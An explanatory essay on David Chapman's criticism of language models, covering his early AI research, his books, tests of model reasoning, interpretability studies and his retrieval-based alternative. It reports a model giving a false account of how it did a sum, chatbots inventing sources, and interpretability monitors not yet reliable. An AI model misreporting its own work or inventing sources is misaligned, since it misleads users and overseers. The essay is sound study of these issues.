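# David Chapman on large language models and ChatGPT

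## Who David Chapman is and what he has written about language models

David Chapman is a writer and former artificial intelligence researcher. Since 2022 he has criticised the technology behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. His criticism appears on Twitter, in his book *Better without AI*, and in the book's technical companion, *Gradient Dissent*. He thinks such programs are unreliable and that nobody understands them well. He thinks the most likely disaster is one in which AI leaves people and institutions unable to make sense of the world.

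Chapman is writing *Meaningness*, an online book about purpose, ethics and the self, in instalments. He says there that he has a degree in mathematics and a doctorate in AI from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that he founded and sold a biotech informatics company. He also writes about Buddhism and about what he calls meta-rationality, the skill of fitting formal methods to their context and purpose.

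### His research on action

In the early 1980s, most AI researchers assumed that a person or a robot acts by first working out a plan in the head and then carrying it out. Chapman and his collaborator Philip Agre came to think that most activity needs no plan. In *Pengi* (1987), they described a program that behaved in complex and apparently planned ways without any explicit model of its world.

A critic, Matthew Ginsberg, objected that such a system would need a ready response for every possible situation, and that the number of situations quickly becomes unmanageable. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied with a second program, Blockhead, which copied a stack of lettered blocks. The 45 blocks in his example can be arranged in about 10<sup>56</sup> ways, and Blockhead stored none of these arrangements. It kept five markers on its image of the scene: one on the block to copy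 next, one on a loose block with the same letter, one at the top of whatever was stacked on that loose block, and two tracking the table and the growing copy. A circuit of 152 logic gates moved the markers and decided which block to move. The program looked only at what mattered for the next move, so it could ignore other differences between arrangements. Chapman granted that Pengi, the more serious program, worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice, and could not recognize some kinds of new situation.

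His doctoral thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman, 1990), applied the approach to language. It describes Sonja, a program that plays a dungeon video game and takes advice from a human onlooker. The meaning of an instruction depends on what Sonja can see and what it is already doing. Suppose the adviser suggests going in and getting the amulet when there are three amulets on the screen, one of them right beside Sonja's character. "In" makes sense only for an amulet inside the room, so Sonja picks one of those. A ghost is blocking the doorway, so Sonja kills it first, although the adviser didn't mention it.

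MIT Press published the thesis as a book in 1991. Carletta (1992) reviewed it in *Briefly Noted* and pointed out that advice could only redirect Sonja's attention and could never suggest anything new to try, whereas people mostly give instruction to teach new ways of seeing a task. ChatGPT, at its release, was nearly the reverse of Sonja, since it could produce text on any subject but had no surroundings to perceive.

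The view of thinking behind these programs appears in "Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity", a 1986 conference paper that Chapman reprinted on Meaningness with an afterword in 2017. He and Agre argued that people mostly deal directly with what is in front of them, and turn to abstract reasoning when a routine breaks down. They took abstract reasoning to be a patchwork of special techniques, mostly learned from one's culture, that only looks like a general-purpose reasoning machine. In one of their examples, Chapman put his spice shelf in alphabetical order and found fourteen bottles of galangal, because on every visit to the shop he had remembered that galangal was hard to find. Alphabetizing, a technique learned from his culture, revealed a habit he could not have discovered by introspection.

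The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose work had inspired much of the paper, wrote to Chapman and his co-author that practically everything in it was wrong. Chapman says it took him some years to see that Dreyfus was right. In 2017 he was still glad to see the paper's central ideas spreading. Those ideas complicate his later criticism, because if human reasoning is itself a patchwork of special cases, finding a patchwork inside a machine does not settle whether the machine reasons.

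In the discussion under chavenet's *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), a post about Chapman's book on the community site MetaFilter, one commenter took the book for the polemic of a man angry that neural networks had won out over whatever he worked on in the late 1980s. That is only partly fair. Chapman and Agre supposed that the mind runs on a very large number of simple connected processors, which is a kind of network. But the connections in their design passed a few fixed tokens and had none of the adjustable numerical weights that language models depend on.

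### How a language model works

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. For example, after "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a far higher probability than "cheese". It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

The model is a neural network, a large collection of simple numerical units whose behaviour depends on adjustable settings called parameters. Its predictions are worthless at first. Training then repeats a cycle, which indepth.dev's *How neural networks learn* explains in general terms. The network makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss function measures the error. A procedure called backpropagation, or backprop, calculates how the error would change with each parameter. These rates of change are called gradients, and a further step uses them to adjust every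 parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method is called gradient descent, hence the pun in *Gradient Dissent*. A language model needs no specially prepared examples for this, because any ordinary text supplies the right next word at every point.

Whatever a language model has learned about grammar or geography is spread across billions of numbers that no person chose individually, rather than written into the program. So two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about how it does it, and much of the argument over Chapman's claims is about how models work.

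A model with only this training continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may well produce a second question, as if continuing an exam paper. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training such a model further. People wrote examples of good replies for it to imitate, then ranked replies that it produced, and more training adjusted its parameters to favor the kinds of reply that people preferred. ChatGPT still writes by predicting the next word, but the further training changed its predictions. Chapman usually calls such systems text generators.

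### What he wrote, and when

Chapman made his first proposal about these systems on Twitter on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. He proposed a different kind of text generator, which would look passages up in a text collection instead of storing everything in the network. The episode notes in Play Podcasts' *Fluidity*, the listing for the audio edition of his book, link to the Twitter thread as the original version of the plan. The date comes from the post's number, 1576195630891819008, because Twitter builds the time of posting into each number. This one corresponds to early afternoon, Greenwich time. Unlike the proposal, his book was partly a reaction to ChatGPT's fame.

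Chapman's *Better without AI* appeared on the web in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, in which hundreds of researchers and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chapman revised his introduction after that. The paperback has a firmer date than the web version, which can change without notice. Cloud Pattern Press published the 218-page paperback on 29 December 2023.

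The audio edition came later still. *Fluidity* finished the main book on 23 June 2024, began *Gradient Dissent* on 21 July, and reached its last chapter on 19 January 2025. These release dates give little indication of when Chapman wrote the chapters. The newest research that Play Podcasts lists with the chapter on text generators is a September 2023 technical report on a small language model called phi-1.5, so Chapman was probably still working on that chapter then or soon after. He was writing about ChatGPT in its first year. In late 2024, developers began to release models trained to work through long chains of reasoning before answering, so his claims about what text generators cannot do need to be checked against those models too.

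On 31 March 2024, Chapman published an issue of his newsletter, *News and Notes*, called "How not to predict the future of AI" and promised new writing on the subject. Judging by their titles, most of the issues that followed, up to January 2025, were about other topics, such as meta-rationality and the theory of breakfast.

Most of this material is still publicly available. Chapman's *Better without AI* is free to read in full on the web and also comes in paperback and Kindle editions. The same site has *Gradient Dissent*, some separate essays and a running commentary on AI news. The recordings are also free, and Chapman's thesis is in MIT's online repository. The Twitter posts are the part of the record most likely to disappear. For the 2022 proposal, the later chapter is a more reliable guide to what he wants.

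### The middle range of dangers

Chapman's thesis in the book is that AI ethics and AI safety have both mostly overlooked disasters worse than those that kill a few million people but short of human extinction. He calls these moderate apocalypses and puts their upper limit at "the scale of our history's worst wars and oppressions". He considers them more likely than extinction, and possible with existing technology. AI ethics studies how governments and companies use present-day systems to sort people unfairly, especially where this repeats older patterns of discrimination. AI safety, as he describes it, studies hypothetical future systems that might kill everyone. He thinks it is a mistake to dismiss either concern.

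In his account, such a disaster would come about as AI systems that nobody can explain take over more and more decisions. Governments then act in ways that make no sense to their own leaders, and companies adopt strategies that their managers don't understand. People may become helpless, or they may revolt against the machines and wreck systems they need to stay alive. His most developed example is Mooglebook, his composite name for the technology companies whose software selects what people see.

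Chapman treats ChatGPT as proof that powerful AI has arrived, and he has no patience with news stories about chatbots saying something rude. He can consider text generators both unreliable and powerful, because a system doesn't have to be right to persuade people or end up in charge of something.

In the book, Chapman first considers what kind of AI people should fear, then describes disaster scenarios and proposes seven types of action as remedies. These include ending digital surveillance, building computer systems that are secure by design, mistrusting machine learning, and giving AI a bad public image so that companies gain less from funding it. He also wants AI shut down unless someone can find a specific path to a good outcome. Several chapters then address the strongest reason for building powerful AI anyway, the hope that it will speed up medicine and science. Chapman thinks better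 scientific institutions could bring much of that benefit without the risk, perhaps with the help of narrow AI tools for particular technical tasks. The last chapters discuss what sort of future people would like.

Another commenter in the MetaFilter discussion found much of this unconvincing. They wrote that the scenario of software stirring up an apocalypse takes "an overly-online view of human behavior", and that Chapman underestimates how well people adapt and does too little to work out how likely his scenarios are. The last criticism has some merit, because Chapman defines his middle range by the size of the harm. The range therefore includes events with quite different causes, and evidence for one is little evidence for the others. He has to argue case by case that they are more likely than extinction.

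### What *Gradient Dissent* adds

The book is for general readers and is mostly about society, while *Gradient Dissent* is about the technology itself. In its opening chapter, as Play Podcasts summarises it, Chapman argues that neural networks are very expensive, poorly understood, deceptive, data-hungry, inherently limited, and unreliable in a way that no one can fix. The next chapter is called "Backpropaganda", his word for misleading talk about neural networks that he says excuses the field from finding out how its products work.

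He then says he wants an understanding of networks that is run-time, task-relevant and algorithmic. By this he means that researchers should be able to say what steps a trained network goes through when it does a particular job that someone cares about. He complains that the field has mostly studied the training process and treated the network as a black box. He offers a chapter on image recognition as evidence that such understanding is possible. Researchers in that field found that the networks check for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns. The next chapter is about text generators, and the short conclusion is about a future without backprop.

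Chapman made much of this complaint before ChatGPT existed. In his 2017 essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, he wrote that a typical AI paper applies some type of program to some type of task and reports the percentage it got right. Such a paper tests no hypothesis, so it doesn't explain why the program succeeded or show whether it would succeed elsewhere. Chapman had seen a research programme fail. He recalls that the AI of the 1950s to the 1980s offered attractive explanations of knowledge and reasoning, and that nearly all proved false when researchers finally tested them hard. Researchers had written programs that built labelled diagrams and had called the diagrams "knowledge". Chapman says he shared the assumptions behind that work until 1986.

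If engineers made text generators reliable and learned exactly how they work, the main charges in the book's companion, *Gradient Dissent*, would no longer apply. But a reliable text generator could also be more persuasive, which might make the book's concerns about persuasion more serious. Chapman seems aware of this difficulty. In the summary of his chapter on better text generators, he proposes that different methods could cure all their defects, then asks whether that would be good or bad.

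## Do language models reason or understand? Chapman's doubts and the evidence from tests and from inside the models

Chapman does not deny that language models can reason. In the introduction to *Better without AI*, he says the discovery that text generators can do multi-step reasoning worries him because it might lead to superhuman reasoning. But in *Gradient Dissent* he calls neural networks deceptive, inherently limited and unfixably unreliable, which can make him sound as if he expects little of the technology.

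Most of this is consistent. A program that often solves hard problems by means nobody can explain may do serious work for months and then fail without warning. The description "inherently limited" is harder to reconcile with a fear of superhuman reasoning. Perhaps a program that runs a network thousands of times and builds on its own results need not have the limits that the network has on a single pass.

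One commenter under chavenet's MetaFilter post complained that Chapman ascribes "deceptive cunning" to mathematics. The complaint about his wording is fair, but his point doesn't require any cunning. Training favors whatever pattern gets the right answers on the examples. People see the right answers and assume the network has found the pattern they would have used, but they may be wrong.

People easily confuse three questions about language models: whether they solve multi-step problems, how they do it, and whether doing it amounts to understanding. Chapman gives a reason to separate them in his 2017 essay on Meaningness, where he says AI has borrowed its ideas of progress from science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle, and that these ideas can't be measured on a common scale. A program that solves hard problems may be a great engineering success even though scientists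 have hardly begun to explain how it works.

### The argument from pictures

Chapman's best evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that label photographs. He cites a 2015 blog post about a sofa with a leopard-print cover that classifiers mistook for a big cat. By February 2016, according to the notes on Play Podcasts, he was saying publicly that such programs probably "cheat" by using color and texture. Mistaking the sofa for a cat is unsurprising if, as he holds, classifiers work by checking for many shallow patterns at once. Spotted fur is excellent evidence of a leopard in most photographs, so a program can score well without detecting the animal's shape.

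Geirhos, Rubisch, Michaelis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, which Chapman cites. They used software that repaints one picture in the texture of another to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture suggested different things, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Volunteers saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories. Several standard networks classified the same images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose the shape 22% of the time and the texture the other 78%.

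Brendel and Bethge (2019), whom Chapman also cites, built a classifier that examined small squares of a picture, each 33 pixels wide, and added up the evidence without regard to how the squares fitted together. Its top five guesses, from a thousand possible labels, included the right one for 87.6% of pictures. A program of the kind Chapman describes can therefore do well on a famous test of vision, so a high score on that test is poor evidence that a program sees as people do.

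The fault may not be "unfixable". Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that it could no longer rely on texture. It then chose the shape 81% of the time. They kept the same network design and still used backprop, so much of the original bias must have come from the training pictures. Dehghani and colleagues (2023), whose paper Chapman lists with the same chapter, reported 87% for a much larger network. Chapman could reply that an outline is a surface feature too, and that engineers can only remove a shortcut after somebody has noticed it. The second reply seems stronger to me, because nobody knows which shortcuts remain to be found.

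### From pictures to text

Language also has surface features. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested whether BERT, an early language model from Google, could choose which of two unstated assumptions made an argument work. It got 77% right, three points below untrained people. But they found that words such as "not" turned up more often in the right answers. When they added a reversed version of every problem, so that these words favored neither choice, BERT's score fell to 53%, about what guessing would give.

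BERT answered in one pass through the network, as an image classifier does. A text generator can write down intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and use them in choosing what to write next. Wei, Wang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Google's PaLM model school arithmetic problems, each preceded by a few solved examples. PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples contained only answers and 56.9% when they also showed the working.

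This weakens the analogy with pictures. A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, so a model that answers immediately has to fit the whole solution into that amount. If it writes out its working first, it does another round of calculation for each word and can use the earlier results. Each round may still consist of many shallow checks in parallel, but a long sequence of rounds can carry out procedures that one round can't, just as a person with pencil and paper can do sums too long to do mentally.

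The reasoning models of late 2024 and after do this at length. The programmer Simon Willison, in *105 posts tagged "llm-reasoning"*, describes the method as "spending more tokens 'reasoning' about a problem". Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Willison puts "reasoning" in quotation marks, and Chapman's argument about pictures can't settle whether the models are actually reasoning.

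### Changing the wording

If a model solves problems by matching their wording, it should make more mistakes when the wording changes but the logic doesn't. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Shahrokhi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* by taking a popular set of school arithmetic problems and changing the names and numbers, or adding a remark irrelevant to the answer.

In one of their problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of these are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? He picks 88 on Sunday, and the smaller ones still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. But some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted five and answered 185. In the training text, a number that follows "but" in a problem like this usually has to be used in the calculation.

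Adding an irrelevant remark to the problems lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points for one small model and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the comparison. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data, which is plausible for the weakest models. But they did not give the same problems to people. Plenty of schoolchildren would also assume that a teacher had mentioned the five small kiwis for a reason, and that mistake would not show that they can't reason.

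Later models do much better on ordinary problems of this sort. Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed or corrected the faulty questions in the original problem set, which had caused many of the errors previously counted against the best models, and published the result as *GSM8K-Platinum*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet made two mistakes in about 1,200 questions on the revised set when it was allowed to write out its reasoning.

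Harder problems still exposed a weakness. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues (2025) made small edits to competition problems so that they looked familiar but could no longer be solved by the usual method. On these problems, o1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 points. Some models used the method they had learned without checking that it still applied, which is the kind of failure Chapman would expect.

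The kiwi problem is no longer much use for testing new models. It has been on the web with its answer since October 2024, so a model may have memorized the answer. A better test is a problem that nobody has solved.

### A proof checked by computer

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

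A computer had checked the proof. This matters for Chapman's argument because a proof-checking program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, however fluent or familiar it looks. Memorization can't explain the proof either, because there was no finished proof to memorize. In the committee's report, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that OpenAI failed to give proper credit to earlier human work on which the proof rests. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and the remaining steps still had to be found.

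So AI systems do solve long multi-step problems, including some that experts had failed to solve. If "inherently limited" means that systems built on backprop cannot do difficult reasoning, the claim is now false. Chapman's worry about where multi-step reasoning might lead looks better founded than it did in 2023. But you can't tell from a correct proof how the system found it. A system can try many ideas and keep one that the checker accepts, but such checkers are rare outside mathematics.

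### What researchers have found inside

Chapman cares most about how the models do what they do, so he demands an understanding that is run-time, task-relevant and algorithmic. In his chapter on AI as science, as Play Podcasts summarises it, he calls the best studies of training "scientifically excellent" but objects that the hypotheses they test have little to do with the concerns of users and society. In his chapter on engineering, he adds that current practice does not qualify as engineering because it lacks a scientific basis. An engineer can work out the load on a bridge before anyone drives over it, but nobody can do the equivalent for a text generator.

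Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel argue in their preprint *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that the mechanism of these networks is known and that treating it as a mystery is mysticism. Engineers can indeed list every multiplication and addition a network performs. But the list would have billions of entries for each word, and it would not provide the higher-level explanation Chapman is asking for, such as why a model subtracted five kiwis.

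Researchers can sometimes supply such an account. Chapman's reading list includes *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small network they had trained to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. They found that it turned each number into angles and added the numbers by combining rotations. When they removed the parts that did this, the network stopped working. Their account is algorithmic and concerns run time. It also describes a general method of addition rather than a collection of shallow checks. But adding on a clock doesn't require a neural network, so the account falls short on task relevance.

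In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the model they found activity representing Texas, which the question doesn't mention, and this activity contributed to the answer, Austin. To check that it was an intermediate step, they replaced it with the activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento. They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was reasoning in two steps and using a shortcut at the same time.

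In the same study, the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the total and the other worked out that the last digit had to be 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from text written by people. This is good evidence for Chapman's word "deceptive", in the sense of misleading without intent. It is also a reason not to treat a written chain of thought as a faithful record of the model's internal computation.

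These results are hard to generalize. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. He wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

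Chapman's complaint that the field has neglected this work is therefore out of date, at least for Anthropic, but his complaint that people don't understand the systems they use has held up well. The work so far gives little support to the idea that language models are image classifiers with words in place of pixels. In the few cases researchers have traced, they found real intermediate steps mixed with shortcuts.

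### Neurons, learning and thinking

In "Backpropaganda", Chapman mainly criticizes the habit of describing these programs in biological and psychological terms. An artificial "neuron" multiplies some numbers by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple formula, which captures very little of what a living cell does. "Learning" is only the adjustment of those weights. Saying that a network has learned to recognize cats can wrongly suggest that it has learned what a child learns, as the elephant-skinned cat shows.

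Companies have since adopted grander words. *LLMs pivot to the aesthetics of thinking* (MacWright, 2025) pointed to Anthropic's "Keep Thinking" advertising campaign and agreed with the writer Robin Sloan that the industry was diluting the words "thinking" and "reasoning". MacWright thought the coding company Cognition was starting to do the same to "understanding".

Changing the vocabulary would not by itself explain any network, and specialists mostly know that their neurons aren't biological. Mechanical language can mislead too. The post *against llm reductionism*, whose writer disclaims any expertise in machine learning, argues that "pattern matching", "look-up tables" and "stochastic parrots" are all bad descriptions of language models. It recalls that when a researcher called an early model a brute-force statistical pattern matcher, the blogger Scott Alexander responded that he was tempted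 to say the same of the researcher's mother. Chapman's own 1986 paper on human reasoning makes it hard for him to object to that comparison.

### Whether it is understanding

Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known case that language models don't understand language in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways and learns which messages tend to follow which. It passes for one castaway until the other, facing a bear, asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer.

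This prediction about what language models would be unable to do has turned out to be wrong, since current models give sensible advice about bears. But Bender and Koller's main claim was that the form of words cannot by itself connect a word to a thing, however much text a system has. Better performance can't refute that claim, because it is about what "meaning" requires.

Bob Carpenter took the other side in *Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent* (2023). He argues that language is about the world, so anything that uses it as well as ChatGPT does must know something about the world and be able to plan. He rejects the objection that a machine producing one word at a time can't be reasoning, because people also speak one word at a time and plan only a little as they go.

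The dispute is partly about what "understanding" means. If it means the ability to draw the right conclusions in unfamiliar cases, then models have a good deal of it, though it varies from task to task, and further tests can measure how much. If it requires a body, experience or direct contact with things, written tests can't settle the question. Most of Chapman's practical criticisms don't depend on the answer. A hospital that uses a text generator needs to know when it will make mistakes, and deciding whether it understands would not help with that.

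### Chapman's remarks since 2024

Chapman does not seem to have announced any change of mind about what the models can do. As of March 2026, he still called artificial intelligence "harmful and risky" on his page *about my sites*.

His other recent comments are mostly about using AI tools to edit his recordings. In January 2025, in notes to the *Meaningness Podcast*, he joked that management had forced him to use AI, and that the resulting transcript bore "nearly zero resemblance to what I said". That November he called another AI transcript "inaccurate and actively misleading in places". These remarks are about speech recognition, so they are weak evidence about whether language models reason. Later that month an acquaintance ran the second transcript through a script that used ChatGPT to clean it up. Chapman replaced the old version with the new one, warning that it might be even less accurate,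 "but it certainly reads better!"

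## Chapman's proposal to replace ChatGPT's design with one based on retrieval

A transcript that reads better but may be less accurate is a small example of what Chapman dislikes about text generators. He makes his full complaint in a chapter of *Gradient Dissent*, dated 27 December 2023 by *Text Ghost*, an issue of The Browser, a newsletter that recommends articles. According to the notes for the audio edition, Fluidity's *Better Text Generation With Science And Engineering* (2025), he finds systems such as ChatGPT highly unreliable, hard to use well, unable to do many things people want, and extremely expensive to develop and run. He says these defects are "inherent in their underlying technology", so he proposes a different design.

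### Fluency and truth

Chapman explains the unreliability using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who say whatever serves their purpose and don't care whether it is true. A student who writes a confident essay about a novel without having read it may get several things right, but only by luck.

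Basic training puts a language model in a similar position because it favors likely text, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. Chapman, quoted in The Browser, calls text generators "genre imitation engines, not knowledge bases". A model asked for a court case may write two surnames, a volume number and a year, because that is what a citation looks like.

Users had noticed this before ChatGPT came out. In *A conversation in which I teach GPT-3 to read a book*, on 17 November 2022, Karlsson (2022) told the model that "if you don't know something, you'll just pretend like you do". Newer models still did it. In *LLM Hallucination Seems Like a Very Big Problem, Not a Mere Speedbump*, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash invented sources for deBoer, then apologized and promised that the next source would be real. He was trying to provoke such errors, so his conversations don't show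 how common they are, but the errors also happen to people who aren't trying. In October 2025, Willison quoted the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who had found that people without a lawyer accounted for most of the US cases in which a court filing contained material invented by AI.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly, Askell and colleagues (2022) asked large models to estimate the probability that their own answers were correct, and the estimates were fairly accurate on many kinds of question. So a model can contain usable information about whether a statement is true and still write a false one. Tom Gruber, a co-founder of the company that created the voice assistant Siri, therefore goes too far when he writes that such a system "does not know and does not care about what is true or false".

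### A small model with a library

An ordinary text generator's facts are spread across its parameters, so nobody can simply find a wrong date and correct it. Chapman proposes to "separate language ability from knowledge", an idea he first sketched on Twitter.

Such a system would work in four steps:

1. Engineers train a small network to write fluently, without trying to make it remember much.
2. They collect texts written by people, divide them into passages and build an index. A common method turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists.
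3. When someone asks a question, the program turns the question into numbers too and fetches the passages that match best.
4. The network writes an answer from those passages, and the program can show the user where they came from.

Separating facts from the mechanism that uses them is an old idea in AI. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), which Chapman lists among his sources, John McCarthy proposed a program that would store its facts as sentences in formal logic and draw conclusions from them. Chapman's library would hold ordinary prose, so nobody would have to translate knowledge into logic.

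He also lists *Copy Is All You Need* (2023), in which Lan and colleagues took the idea further. Their program wrote by copying words and whole phrases from a text collection, one after another. Human judges preferred its output to that of a standard model of similar size, and the program could switch to a new subject when the researchers gave it a new collection. But a program that copies phrases only from true sentences can still combine them into a false one.

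A separate library might also ease disputes over copyright. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on public-domain or freely licensed text and kept legally riskier text in a collection that the model could consult. Developers could remove a work from the collection if its owner objected, without retraining the model. On unfamiliar kinds of text, access to the collection closed about 90% of the performance gap between this model and one trained on both kinds of text.

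### One question, two designs

Fortune (2023) reported that in a February 2023 promotional video, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken such a picture in 2004, and the James Webb was not launched until 2021.

When asked which telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, an ordinary language model can draw only on its parameters. In 2022, articles about telescopes, distant planets and historic firsts constantly mentioned James Webb, so the model may rate that name the most likely. The name is wrong, but it fits the sentence as well as the right one, and the model never checks its answer against a document.

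A retrieval system searches first, and if it finds a history of the subject, the network only has to copy the name. But the search could easily return NASA's September 2022 announcement that Webb had taken its first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, and the network could misreport this as the first such image ever taken. The collection could also contain a page that is wrong. Even with the right passage, the network may write the name it learned in training, and datahacker.rs' *Introduction to Retrieval Augmented Language Modeling* warns that an answer can still contradict its source.

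The advantage is that a user can open the passage and find the mistake, but only if the citations are good. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, checked four early search chatbots and found that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the chatbots' sentences.

### How far the experiments support him

Chapman's proposal requires that a library can replace much of a network's size and that a small network can write well. As evidence for the first, he could cite RETRO, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2021). It had 7.5 billion parameters and retrieved text from a collection of about two trillion tokens. RETRO divided text into chunks of 64 tokens. To predict each chunk, it used passages similar to the previous chunk, along with the text that followed those passages in the collection. On a large and varied set of test documents,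 it did about as well as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

That comparison measured how well the systems predicted text, not whether their answers were true. After further training to answer questions that people had typed into Google, RETRO got 45.5% right, while some earlier retrieval systems had passed 50%. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (Norlund et al., 2023) also found that most of the benefit of retrieval came from passages that shared exact wording with the test text. RETRO had often found something to copy. This is less impressive as a general ability, but it would hardly trouble Chapman, who wants a system that reuses human writing.

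Atlas, from Izacard and colleagues (2022), is better evidence for Chapman's proposal because it was tested on factual questions. It had 11 billion parameters and looked up passages from Wikipedia and the wider web. After training on 64 examples of the same Google questions, it answered 42% correctly. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and did not look up passages, got about 40%, also with 64 examples. The researchers could also bring Atlas's answers up to date by swapping an old copy of Wikipedia for a newer one.

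But more than half of Atlas's answers were still wrong. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, many of which require some working out, Atlas scored 47.9%, while DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and no library, scored 67.5%. Retrieval compensated for a smaller network much better on trivia than on exams.

Chapman cites *TinyStories* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, to support the claim that small networks can write well. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write many stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Networks with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, could write several paragraphs of grammatical and mostly consistent narrative. GPT-2 models with more than ten times as many parameters, trained on ordinary web text, often became incoherent.

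The childish vocabulary may not have been essential. *Readability ≠ Learnability* (2025) describes small models that learned to write coherently about as well from adult-level text as from text for children. That helps Chapman's case, since a legal assistant, for example, has to write for adults. But the adult texts followed the same templates as the children's ones, so they were far more uniform than the writing a general-purpose system has to handle.

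*TinyStories* also did not produce a fluent model that lacked knowledge. Quanta Magazine pointed out that even a children's story requires some facts about the world. A writer has to know that a dropped cup may break and that a child who loses a toy will be sad. No library could supply every such fact just when it is needed. Language ability and knowledge overlap, so an engineer would have to decide how much common sense to leave in the network.

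### The argument from scale

Chapman's design goes against the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern Branwen defended in a 2020 essay. Branwen argued that networks gain new and more general abilities as engineers make them larger and train them on more data, without needing clever new designs. Chapman cites that essay along with Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which recalls that AI methods built around human insight repeatedly lost to simpler ones that used more computing power.

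Chapman replies that performance has improved with size largely because bigger networks store more facts, indirectly and unreliably. If so, companies are paying for an enormous, faulty memory when an ordinary database would be cheaper and more accurate. His claim has some support, since across models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, stored factual knowledge grows considerably faster with size than command of language does.

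But the exam scores suggest that increasing size also improved abilities that are hard to put in a database. Goedecke, a software engineer who likes the idea of a small model with search, says the main reason to doubt it is that reasoning may itself require a lot of background knowledge. A doctor who has to look up every disease, for example, won't know which one to look up. Reasoning models later solved long multi-step problems, but it is still unclear how small a network could do such work.

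### Search added to large models

Companies adopted retrieval quickly but mostly kept their large networks. Microsoft combined an OpenAI model with web search in its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a full search feature in October 2024. In these products, the large model usually generates a search query, receives the results as part of its input and then generates an answer. This design is easier to build than RETRO, which needs a specially designed network.

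One attempt to enlarge RETRO suggests another reason its design didn't spread. In *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping, McAfee and colleagues (2023) built a version with 48 billion parameters and trained it to follow instructions. When they removed the part that processed retrieved passages separately and put the passages in the ordinary input instead, the model did about as well.

In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, a conference organizer, the researcher Jack Morris compared retrieval with two alternatives, putting a whole collection of documents into the model's input and training the model further on the collection. Putting everything into the input works for a small company's records but becomes expensive as the collection grows. Further training stores the knowledge in the model's parameters, from which Chapman wants to remove it.

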